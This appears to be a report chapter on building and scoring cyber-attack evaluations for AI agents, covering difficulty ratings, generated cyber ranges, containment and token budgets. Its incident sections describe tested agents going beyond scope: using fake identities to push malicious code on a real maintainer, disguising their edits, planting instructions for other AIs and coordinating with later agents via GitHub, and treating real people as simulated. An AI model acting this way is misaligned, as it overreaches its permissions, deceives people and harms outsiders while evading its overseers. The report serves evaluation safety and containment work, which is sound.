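Irregular divides CyScenarioBench into three nested levels. The task level tests a single skill and provides a baseline. It involves no sequencing or adaptation, so a failure is easy to interpret, but a success shows little about whether the agent can coordinate a campaign.

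The path level follows one branch of the tree through several steps. It tests whether the model can plan and keep track of a long run of information. But the designer has already selected the branch, which removes much of the choice between routes. In the library example, the designer would tell the residents to win by petition and check whether they got the signatures, the debate and the coverage in the right order, so they could pass without considering the courts.

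The campaign level opens the whole tree and adds friction and uncertainty. Irregular regards it as the level that measures adaptation, recovery and competence from start to finish. It also takes the most design work and would be damaged most by a leak. Secrecy protects the benchmark, but outsiders then can't check whether the alternative routes work or whether one is so easy that the tree effectively has only one path. Irregular itself notes that its instruments for tracking how errors build up over a long run are coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several agents working together.

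Running all three levels on related material is more useful than running the campaign alone. An agent that passes the tasks but fails the path has trouble connecting steps. If it passes several paths but fails the campaign, it probably has trouble choosing between routes or coping with friction.

A list of the attack stages that a benchmark covers is a poor substitute for this structure. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues, in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, mapped six benchmarks onto MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques and found little coverage of the stages after the first break-in. In one benchmark, 69 percent of the coverage was of the initial stages and 15 percent was of the later ones. They consider this a serious mismatch because, according to a figure they cite, attackers spend about 80 percent of their time moving between machines. That figure comes from a security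 company's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. They also point out that such a mapping can't show how tasks depend on each other. A benchmark could therefore cover every stage with separate puzzles without including a campaign.

### How SOLVE+ rates a scenario

Once a campaign is specified, it needs a difficulty rating so that people can tell whether completing it is impressive. The most detailed public method is version 0.5 of SOLVE+, which Irregular published in 2026. According to *Introducing SOLVE+*, designers rate each scenario once, before any model attempts it. They divide the scenario into steps and score each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, intelligence gathering, operational security (staying hidden) and social engineering. They give a sixth capability, planning and orchestration, one score for the whole scenario.

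Written guidelines define what the scores mean. For one part of intelligence gathering, 0 means the designers provide the target's details, and 10 means a hardened target that actively works against anyone studying it. Decisions about the agent's starting access and the resistance it faces therefore directly affect the rating. If the tester gives the agent a network map, the score for finding its way around should fall.

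Two formulas combine the numbers. For a step with capability scores c1 to c5,

step score = ln(e^c1 + … + e^c5 − 4)

and for a scenario of n steps with step scores s1 to sn and orchestration score orch,

total = orch/5 + ln(e^s1 + … + e^sn − (n − 1))

A capability that a step doesn't need scores 0 and adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, which the subtraction cancels. The calculation is easier if each score gets a weight of e^score − 1, and the result is the logarithm of 1 plus the total weight. Scores of 3.0 and 1.9 have weights of 19.1 and 5.7, which total 24.8, and ln(25.8) is 3.2, as Irregular reports. Two scores of 3.0 have a total weight of 38.2, and ln(39.2) is 3.7, which also matches.

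Irregular's worked example is a scenario that MITRE built from the known methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In MITRE's *APT29 Operations Flow*, someone opens a malicious file from a mass mailing and the attacker quickly takes whatever data is within reach. The attacker then realizes the victim is valuable, switches to stealthier tools and moves further into the network. Irregular divides the scenario into ten steps and gives it an orchestration score of 4.2 and a total score of 5.4, which is in the medium band, for experienced security researchers. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scores 3.4. Collecting and removing data from the first machine scores 3.0, and collecting data again on the second scores 0.8.

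These figures are consistent. Orchestration contributes 4.2/5 = 0.84, leaving 4.56 for the ten steps, which corresponds to a combined weight of about 95. The three steps above account for 49 of that weight. If the other seven were equally hard, each would score about 2.0, which is plausible for a scenario whose hardest step scores 3.4.

The example also has a weakness as a test of coordination. Its one real decision is whether the victim deserves more effort, and in MITRE's script the answer is always yes. An agent that pursued every victim without thinking would get it right. To test the decision, a designer would have to add victims who are not worth pursuing and penalize the agent for the time it spends on them.

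### What the formula assumes

Irregular explains the logarithm by saying that each point on the scale is a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the hardest capability determines a step's score and the others change it slightly. This is true when one score is well above the rest, but much less so over a long chain of similar steps. In the APT29 scenario, the hardest step accounts for less than a third of the combined weight, and the combined score for all ten steps is more than a point higher than the hardest step's score.

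A hypothetical scenario of 32 steps, each scored 3.0, scores 6.4 before orchestration. Every step is in the easy band, which Irregular describes as solvable by a newcomer, yet the scenario is near the top of the medium band. If one of the steps rises to 7.0, the scenario rises only to 7.4. The scale uses one number for both the effort a scenario takes and the skill it requires. Adding the steps' weights makes sense for effort, because 32 easy jobs take 32 times as long as one. It makes less sense for skill, since a patient newcomer might finish all 32.

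Doubling the number of equally hard steps also adds at most 0.7 points in the formula, regardless of the agent, but in the reliability arithmetic of the previous section the effect depends on the agent. Going from 32 steps to 64 lowers the chance of success from 72 percent to 53 percent for an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right, and from 19 percent to under 4 percent for one that gets 95 percent right. A SOLVE+ total therefore can't be used as a measure of an agent's chance of finishing.

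The formula also has no term for interaction between skills. Irregular says operational security compounds difficulty the most, because staying hidden makes any other task harder. But the formula combines a 3.0 for exploitation and a 1.9 for stealth into 3.2 whether the two scores belong to the same step or to different steps. Designers therefore have to use their judgment to account for any compounding when they assign the scores.

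The orchestration term is added to the logarithm, so it multiplies the combined difficulty of all the steps. The multiplier is e^0.84, or 2.3, for APT29, and at most e^2, or 7.4. Irregular considered treating orchestration like the other capabilities. That would have lowered the APT29 total slightly, to about 5.1, but the difference is much larger at the top of the scale. Ten steps of 3.0 with an orchestration score of 10 come to 7.3 under the published formula and 10.0 under the alternative. The two-point cap implies that coordination can't turn easy steps into a top-level operation unless there are a great many steps. Irregular calls the cap its current best estimate, based on its own data, and has released SOLVE+ early to get comments.

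Some outside evidence supports the older part of the scale. Irregular compared the original SOLVE scores of 16 challenges with the results of a 2023 hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. The scores explained about 83 percent of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72 percent of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. Those challenges tested the analysis and exploitation of code, so the result is not evidence for the orchestration term. In an earlier version of *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular warned that the single total "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate scores. A tester should publish the scores for every step and show orchestration separately.

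### Does the cap contradict the doctrine?

SOLVE+ gives coordination at most two points out of about ten, which conflicts less than it seems to with the Marines' high ranking of command and control. SOLVE+ rates how difficult a scenario is for people, not how much damage would follow or how much of a result came from coordination. Something can be indispensable without being very difficult. For example, adding the address box to the residents' petition took no skill, but every signature depended on it.

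Difficulty for humans and difficulty for models might also diverge significantly, as Irregular acknowledged when it introduced SOLVE. An experienced professional routinely keeps a plan in mind for a week, but this may be much harder for a model that can break a cipher in minutes. For an agent with strong technical skills that struggles to follow long plans, the orchestration that adds two points to the rating could determine whether it finishes at all.

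The argument for measuring coordination depends partly on its being scarce among attackers. If it were very scarce, a scale based on human ability should rate it as very hard, but Irregular's data apparently didn't lead it to do so. This is mild evidence that skilled people find the technical steps harder than coordinating them. It doesn't apply well to novices, and Irregular suggests accounting for the difference by treating a model's help as the gap between what its user could do alone and what they can do with the model. The same SOLVE+ profile then implies a large gap for a beginner and a small one for a state.

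### Choosing a domain

Network intrusion is the default domain because computers keep good records, so a program can check whether the agent reached a machine, obtained an account or removed a file, without anyone judging how well it did. Intrusion also has the dependencies, hidden information and possible resistance that a campaign needs. But it tests technical skill and coordination together, so a poor result may only mean that the agent couldn't do one of the steps.

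The final outcome of a fraud is nearly as easy to score. In April 2026, MITRE (2026) announced the Fight Fraud Framework, a catalog of the methods used in cyber-enabled financial fraud. SecurityWeek reports that it includes two stages specific to fraud, positioning and monetization, because a fraudster gains nothing from access until value has moved. A simulated bank could show whether the money arrived and whether the bank later took it back. The framework is a reference for defenders, not a test of agents, but Attack Flow now supports it, so a designer could diagram a fraud scenario in the same notation as an intrusion. Planning around delays and controls should carry over between fraud and intrusion. Deceiving people is harder to simulate. CyScenarioBench already contains simulated employees whose reactions Irregular bases on behavior observed in security research, and a fraud test would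 need similar simulated customers and bank staff.

Success in an influence operation is hard to measure because the objective is to change people's minds. A program can count accounts and posts, check that they appeared on schedule and look for contradictions between invented personas, but none of this shows that anyone was persuaded. Trying the campaign on the public would be unethical, and a simulated audience is persuaded by whatever its designers decided would persuade it. A simulation of whether an employee gives out a password is easier to defend than one of whether a voter changes sides. A tester could still use influence operations to see whether an agent keeps a long plan consistent and revises it when the audience reacts badly, but the score would measure only coordination, not persuasion.

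A harmless stand-in, such as running a simulated business, avoids most of these difficulties. The final balance is an objective score, the steps depend on each other over months of simulated time, and the designers can publish everything without helping an attacker. YC-Bench, covered in a later section, is one such test. If planning and orchestration are general abilities, as Irregular holds, some of the performance it measures should carry over to intrusions. But mistakes in a business, like those in a software project, are easier to recover from than mistakes in an intrusion, and the feedback is clearer. A designer can make the simulation more like an intrusion by adding a hostile competitor, unreliable reports and a few decisions that can't be undone.

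A tester can begin to measure how much coordination ability transfers from a business to an intrusion by running the same agents with the same scaffold in both. If the agents rank in a similar order, even among those with equal technical skills, the business is a fair first screen for coordination; otherwise, the tester has to pay for the cyber range.

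## Building the test environment and keeping it contained

A cyber range turns the written specification into machines, accounts and files that an agent can act on. Its builders want the campaign to be difficult in the ways they intended and the agent's actions to stay inside the simulation. In the summer of 2026, testers at several organizations found that agents had acted against real people and companies during cyber evaluations. Some of the features that made the tests realistic also allowed these incidents, so builders have to plan for containment from the start.

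### Hand-built and generated ranges

Experts can build a range by hand, designing one network and the attack path through it. This lets them include the decisions they want to see the agent make, such as whether to spend more effort on a victim, but they can't build many ranges this way. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RangeFactory* that existing multi-machine benchmarks rely on small, fixed collections of expert designs. An agent's score may then depend on the peculiarities of a few networks, and if the solution to one leaks, testers have few others to replace it with.

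RangeFactory generates ranges by joining environments that each contain one publicly known software vulnerability. For the attacks to form a campaign, each must give the intruder the access that the next one requires. An attack that only lets the intruder read files can't lead to one that requires running commands. Even when the access is sufficient, the next attack may fail from the compromised machine because a network rule blocks it or the machine lacks a necessary tool.

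The system checks these connections in three stages:

1. AI agents attack each environment separately and record what the attack needed and what it made possible. This worked for 239 of 257 environments.
2. Other agents fill templates of company networks, which have three layers with one vulnerable machine in each. They reject combinations whose requirements don't match, which reduced 23,789 proposals to 1,840 candidate ranges.
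3. More agents attack each candidate from beginning to end with the recorded procedures to hand, while a separate program verifies the result. Of the 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed.

More than a third of the candidates that looked sound failed when they were run, which is a good reason to run hand-built ranges from end to end as well. Deploying and validating a candidate took 16 minutes on average, so the check is quick once the components exist. In a random sample of 150 accepted ranges, Jiang and colleagues found that 146 preserved the original vulnerability's behavior.

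The 1,148 ranges contain only 287 distinct chains, each placed in four networks with different amounts of background equipment, and all of them come from five templates. Validation also makes the ranges easier on average, because it removed any chain that the validating agents couldn't finish, even if a stronger agent could have. Those agents all used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had an hour and 300 turns.

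Jiang and colleagues then tested leading attack agents without the recorded procedures. Among the runs that got past the entry machine, between 24.5 and 47.0 percent failed to complete the rest of the path, which they call a sustained-compromise gap. Breaking in is therefore a poor guide to finishing, but the gap is weak evidence of a coordination problem, because ordinary technical failures could account for all of it. Two machines remained after the entry machine. If an agent broke into each one 87 percent of the time, about a quarter of these runs would fail, and at 73 percent about 47 percent would.

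A fairer test would compare an agent's success on the same vulnerability at the entry point of a chain and deeper in one. RangeFactory's ranges use each vulnerability in about four chains on average, so they may allow this comparison for vulnerabilities that appear at more than one depth.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) uses fewer and more detailed environments. Its eight simulated company networks contain 156 internal machines, including wikis, AI applications and systems for building software. The networks restrict which machines can reach each other, so an agent has to work out where it can go from each machine it compromises. A separate set of tasks covers 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications.

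Each AgentCyberRange network comes with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the address of the entry point. The middle level adds a map of the network, and the highest adds the specific vulnerabilities and some hints. AgentCyberRange tested six systems, and the best, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks inside company networks, and 46.3 percent with more concrete hints. GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken, failed more than half the tasks even with much of the searching done for it, so finding the weaknesses was only part of its difficulty.

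### Routes, size and false leads

A range can have one planted route to the objective, several or none. A single route is the easiest to check and divide into milestones. Several routes test how the agent chooses between them, but the builders must validate each one. A range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is closest to a real target, but a failure there is hard to interpret because the range may have had no workable route to the objective.

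Builders often don't know how many routes lead to the goal in their range. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that each of their ranges has a working route but don't claim it is the only one. In AgentCyberRange, agents found vulnerabilities outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in a popular program. A tester therefore needs to record which route an agent took as well as whether it reached the goal.

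Adding machines to a range makes the search harder without necessarily making the campaign longer. RangeFactory's matched networks keep the chain the same while the surroundings grow, so if an agent repeatedly finishes a chain in the small network and fails in the large one, the extra machines are the likely cause. For testing coordination, a longer chain of dependent steps would be more useful than a few hundred idle machines.

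False leads test whether an agent can give up on an unpromising line of attack. AgentCyberRange includes services with no vulnerability, which take up the agent's time, and some of its ranges have honeypots, decoys that expose an intruder who touches them. A fair false lead includes a clue that it is false. In the library example, the false lead could be a councillor who sounds sympathetic but has voted for every previous sale. If the voting record were secret, the test would penalize the residents for bad luck.

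### Repeating a run

Liu and colleagues ran each system three times and found that results were unstable from one run to the next. Three runs can easily mislead a tester. If an agent completes a range in 30 percent of its runs (an invented figure), the chance that all three runs fail is about 34 percent. With ten runs, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 3 percent.

Repeated runs are comparable only if each starts from the same state. AgentCyberRange has a program that resets the environment between runs, because an account or file left over from an earlier attempt would give the next agent a head start. The range itself can also introduce variation, particularly if it has simulated staff. Staff who follow a fixed script treat every agent alike but can't respond sensibly to unexpected questions. Staff played by an AI model can, but their answers vary, so two runs may differ because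 the receptionist was more trusting in one of them.

Simulated people also create a safety problem. An agent that has met simulated employees inside the range has some reason to think that anyone else it meets is simulated too, so the instructions should list the people who are part of the exercise.

### Monitoring and release

Builders need to distinguish the monitoring inside a scenario from the monitoring of the test. Simulated security software is part of the campaign, and the agent may legitimately try to avoid it. A tester who isn't measuring stealth can leave this software out. But every test needs someone to watch the agent from outside, using logs and network controls that the agent can't alter.

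The builders also have to decide whether to publish the range. Liu and colleagues released their environments and software so that others could repeat the tests, whereas Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench private so that models can't learn the answers. Builders who use a generator can publish the method and keep a fresh set of ranges private. Models then can't learn the combinations of vulnerabilities in those ranges, but they may still remember many of the individual vulnerabilities. Those in RangeFactory, for example, became public between 2010 and 2026.

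Recordings of successful runs are probably more sensitive than the ranges, since they show how to carry out the attacks. Jiang and colleagues recorded 5,541 attempts, labeled by outcome, and suggest that the recordings could help train future attack agents. Other testers need only the environment and the scoring program to check a result, so there is less reason to publish the recordings.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

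In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one, 122 runs in all, to compare the two ranges. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 runs.

AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was affected in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their combined 44.

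In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

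One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This broke containment and also spoiled the measurement, because the runs were no longer independent and some of a later agent's progress was an earlier agent's work.

The agents used the internet access that AISI had given them. None of them broke out of the sandbox, the isolated virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

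### What caused it

AISI's main explanation is that the agents pursued the task persistently and tried any way they could find to complete it. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But that can't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same thing when they had the instructions they needed.

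AISI also named several failures of its own. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet against others. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. It also had no system designed to monitor the evaluation while it ran.

The large gap between the rates for Mythos 5 (one in five) and GPT-5.6 Sol (one in 35) suggests that the setup was not the only cause, although the comparison is rough unless the faulty prompts affected both models equally. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation with simulated targets to study the model's part. Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack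 would harm real people. The researchers found similar behavior in other companies' models, but it was most prominent in Mythos 5.

The agent's reasoning during the incident was similarly inconsistent. In passages quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it appears to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. Stating the limits clearly might have prevented some of the actions, but a tester can't rely on an agent to apply them correctly when it can convince itself that real people are simulated.

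AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes. By 1 October it had made them and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It now designs evaluations on the assumption that an agent may exceed its instructions, and includes a check that the intended route works. That check is also useful for measuring ability, because an agent's failure on an unsolvable range is not evidence of what it can or can't do.

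### Incidents at OpenAI and Irregular

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* describes an incident at OpenAI before the one at AISI. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its internal systems and halted its cyber evaluations. The next day it connected the activity to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack became public on 21 July, four days before the out-of-scope activity at AISI began. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that capable agents could now get around technical controls and collaborate through unapproved channels.

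Irregular's tests failed differently. OpenAI says that Irregular meant to isolate them from the internet, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. CyberScoop reports that the tested models included Mythos 5, Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some models took offensive actions in the real world as a result. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which engineers had invented a name for the target company without realizing that it matched an obscure real domain. The instructions also gave the target's addresses inside the simulation, and the models stayed there in the vast majority of runs but went outside it in a handful.

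Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Telling an agent that everything is simulated is therefore risky, because if the isolation fails, the tester has in effect told the agent that real systems are acceptable targets.

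### Realism against containment

Testers have good reasons to include the two features that caused trouble, internet access and open-ended objectives. Real attackers use the internet to find tools and information, so an agent without it may look weaker than it is. An open-ended objective, like a mission order, leaves the planning to the agent. But both also let the agent try things the tester never considered, some of which may affect people outside the test.

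The tester can avoid much of the conflict by separating what an agent needs to read from what it needs to change. An agent looking for a program or a manual can use a local copy of the relevant sites. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a similar approach, which the company calls "building an offline world". The copy will be incomplete, and an agent may fail because a tool it needed was missing. The tester can find such cases by searching the logs for requests the copy couldn't meet, then add the missing material and rerun the test.

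Tests of campaigns that involve contacting people or changing public software need simulated people and software projects, so that no real maintainer is put at risk. These simulations can be realistic enough to be useful. When Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the July evaluation with simulated targets, Mythos 5 showed the same faulty reasoning as in the original incident. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in another simulation, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

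Isolation has to be strong enough for an agent whose abilities the tester doesn't yet know, since the test is meant to measure them. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Even an agent that stays inside can learn a lot about its surroundings. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. In a post on the July incident, AISI (2026) set the standard that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

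The objective can stay open-ended if the tester states its limits and gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. The instructions might say that reporting "I found no way to do this within the limits" is a valid end to the run. That would remove some of the pressure AISI describes, but an agent might give up too early. The tester should therefore run the range with and without that sentence. The tester should also check every run for rule-breaking before counting it as a success, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

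An offline range will still lose some realism, so its score may understate what the same agent could do with the whole internet. The tester should report the score with that warning. Testing offline is still better than testing on the live internet, because nobody outside the test agreed to be part of it.

### Judging a setup

Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access, limiting its permissions, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. With the incidents of 2026 in mind, a reader who wants to know whether a score is meaningful could ask:

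- Did someone complete the campaign in its final form, using the same prompt and access as the agent?
- How many times did each agent run, and did every run start from a clean copy?
- Do the logs show which route the agent took and whether it had help from outside the range?

Someone deciding whether a run should go ahead at all needs answers to different questions:

- What can the agent reach outside the range, and who approved each connection?
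- Do any of the invented names or addresses belong to someone real?
- Would the containment hold if the agent ignored every instruction about scope?
- Has a model at least as capable as the one under test tried to break the containment?
- Who is watching while the agent runs, and have they practiced cutting it off and revoking its credentials?

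## Running the agent and scoring how far it gets

The tester chooses the tools, the safeguards and the number of runs, as well as the scaffold and the token budget. A model can fail a range under one set of choices and complete it under another. AISI's published results from three ranges of increasing difficulty show how much a reader must know to interpret a result such as "3 out of 10".

### Three ranges from AISI

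The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate network from earlier sections. It has four subnets (separate sections of a network) and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 3 of 10 runs, with up to 100 million tokens for each. A later version of the same model completed 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Last Ones is easier than many real targets because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alerts.

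Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet models completed it later than The Last Ones, which has 32, so step count is a poor guide to a range's difficulty. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs. AISI cautions that the early failures don't show weakness with industrial equipment, because the agent got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

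Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to the objective, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agents started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. They received only the objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research area.

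OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

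The two Astra models showed that Zero Energy can be completed, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about its abilities. However, completing it may have been easier than AISI intended. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router meant the agents could reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. The agents could therefore skip part of the planned campaign.

AISI lists several other caveats. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections that worked badly with the range's virtual machines, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. The lack of defenders makes the network easier to attack, but the lack of old equipment probably makes it harder.

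### Scaffold, memory and feedback

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study by AISI researchers and others, is the most careful public work on how run settings affect scores. Its main experiment gave six models the same simple scaffold. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so their scores are a lower bound on what the models can do. A shared scaffold is right for comparing models, but for judging danger, the scaffold should match what the chosen attacker could obtain, even if it suits one model better than another.

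Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten the history. In the June study, the scaffold used context compaction, replacing earlier turns with a summary written by the model once the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65 percent of what the model with the smallest context window could hold. A bad summary is particularly harmful in a campaign. If it leaves out a password or a route that has already failed, the agent may repeat hours of work, and the run will look like a failure of planning. A tester who finds an agent repeating itself should compare its summaries with the full log before blaming the model's planning.

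How a scaffold handles history also affects how many steps an agent can take within a token budget. The study's budgets count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and the model rereads the history at every step. If the history averages 65,000 tokens (an invented but plausible figure), a budget of 100 million tokens allows only about 1,500 steps. Halving the history's length would allow about twice as many. Two testers can therefore report the same budget of 100 million tokens but give their agents very different numbers of actions.

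Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, letting models submit repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. In AISI's cyber tests, the agent learned whether it had finished the whole task but not whether it had made partial progress. This seems fair for The Last Ones, because a real intruder isn't told about partial progress either. If a scaffold reported each milestone as the agent reached it, the agent would no longer need to notice its own errors, and the test couldn't measure how well it recovers from them.

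### How large a budget is large enough

The effect of a larger token budget varies greatly between tests. In the June study, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. All ten models tested on 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

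AISI has also found that around 8 percent of its narrow, atomic cyber tasks could be solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some needed as many as 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

A tester can check whether a budget was large enough by looking at the end of the curve. If y is the average score at a given number of tokens, the June study estimates the remaining growth as

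(y(limit) − y(limit/2)) / log10(2)

which is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. It treats anything below 1 as a plateau. Suppose an agent averages 40 percent of steps at 50 million tokens and 43 percent at 100 million (invented figures). The result is about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the limit is still holding the agent back.

On The Last Ones, three of the five models in the study were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leveled off at a low score, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had leveled off at a high score, whereas AISI had earlier found the first checkpoint still improving at 100 million tokens. When an agent finishes some runs but not others, a plateau suggests that the unfinished runs are stuck rather than slow, so restarting them might help more than extending them.

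The figures from Zero Energy show how easily a token limit can lead to underestimating an agent's ability. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, so at least six of its 12 runs used that many or more. With a limit of 50 million, the same runs would have produced at most six completions. With a limit of 2.5 million, which AISI uses for some of its narrow tasks, the agent would very likely have completed none. If the agent had known about the lower limit, it might have used fewer tokens, but probably not 29 times fewer.

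The June study recommends publishing the whole curve, because the high end shows what well-resourced actors could do and the low end shows what actors with fewer resources could do. This distinction may matter less for cyber ranges, where even a poor attacker can afford the high end. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

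### Safeguards and refusals

AI developers filter out misuse and also train models to refuse harmful requests. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. A tester who leaves safeguards on instead measures how much of the ability a user can reach. Both numbers are useful, but a score that mixes them is not, because a refusal in the middle of a campaign lowers the total in the same way as a failure of skill.

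DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, and AISI got around this by retrying a few times. Scoring each refusal as a failure would have underestimated the model's ability. For open-weight models, the score without safeguards matters more, since users can often remove refusal training and run the model without the developer's filters.

### Completions and average steps

The simplest score is the share of runs that reach the objective. It is closest to what an attacker cares about, but it is the same for an agent that always fails at the first step as for one that always fails at the last. By this measure, every model scored zero on The Last Ones until April 2026, though some got much further than others.

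AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Most of the six-step gap comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, which leaves about 124 for the seven failed runs, or just under 18 each. That is only about two more than Opus 4.6's average.

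Agents with different records can also have the same average. The Decoder shows GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaging around 22 steps with 100 million tokens. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5 two completions in ten runs (AISI's later figure is three), so its failed runs must have gone slightly further than Mythos Preview's. An agent that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average and no completions. The tester should publish the result of every run, which takes one line for ten runs.

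Averaging steps also gives every step equal weight, although one may take a minute and the next may be the hardest part of the campaign. Because the steps come in sequence, an agent that gets stuck early cannot show what it could do later, as happened with the first checkpoint on Cooling Tower.

The number of runs behind an average can change partway along a chart. For The Last Ones, AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million. If the average jumps just after 10 million tokens, that may be because it no longer includes the other ten runs.

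### Milestones and their history

Milestones partly solve the problem of unequal steps by marking the states that matter. For the residents fighting the sale of their library, the milestones might be a valid petition, a date for the debate and a majority of councillors. AISI's charts of The Last Ones show milestones as lines, so readers can see where in the attack an average run ends.

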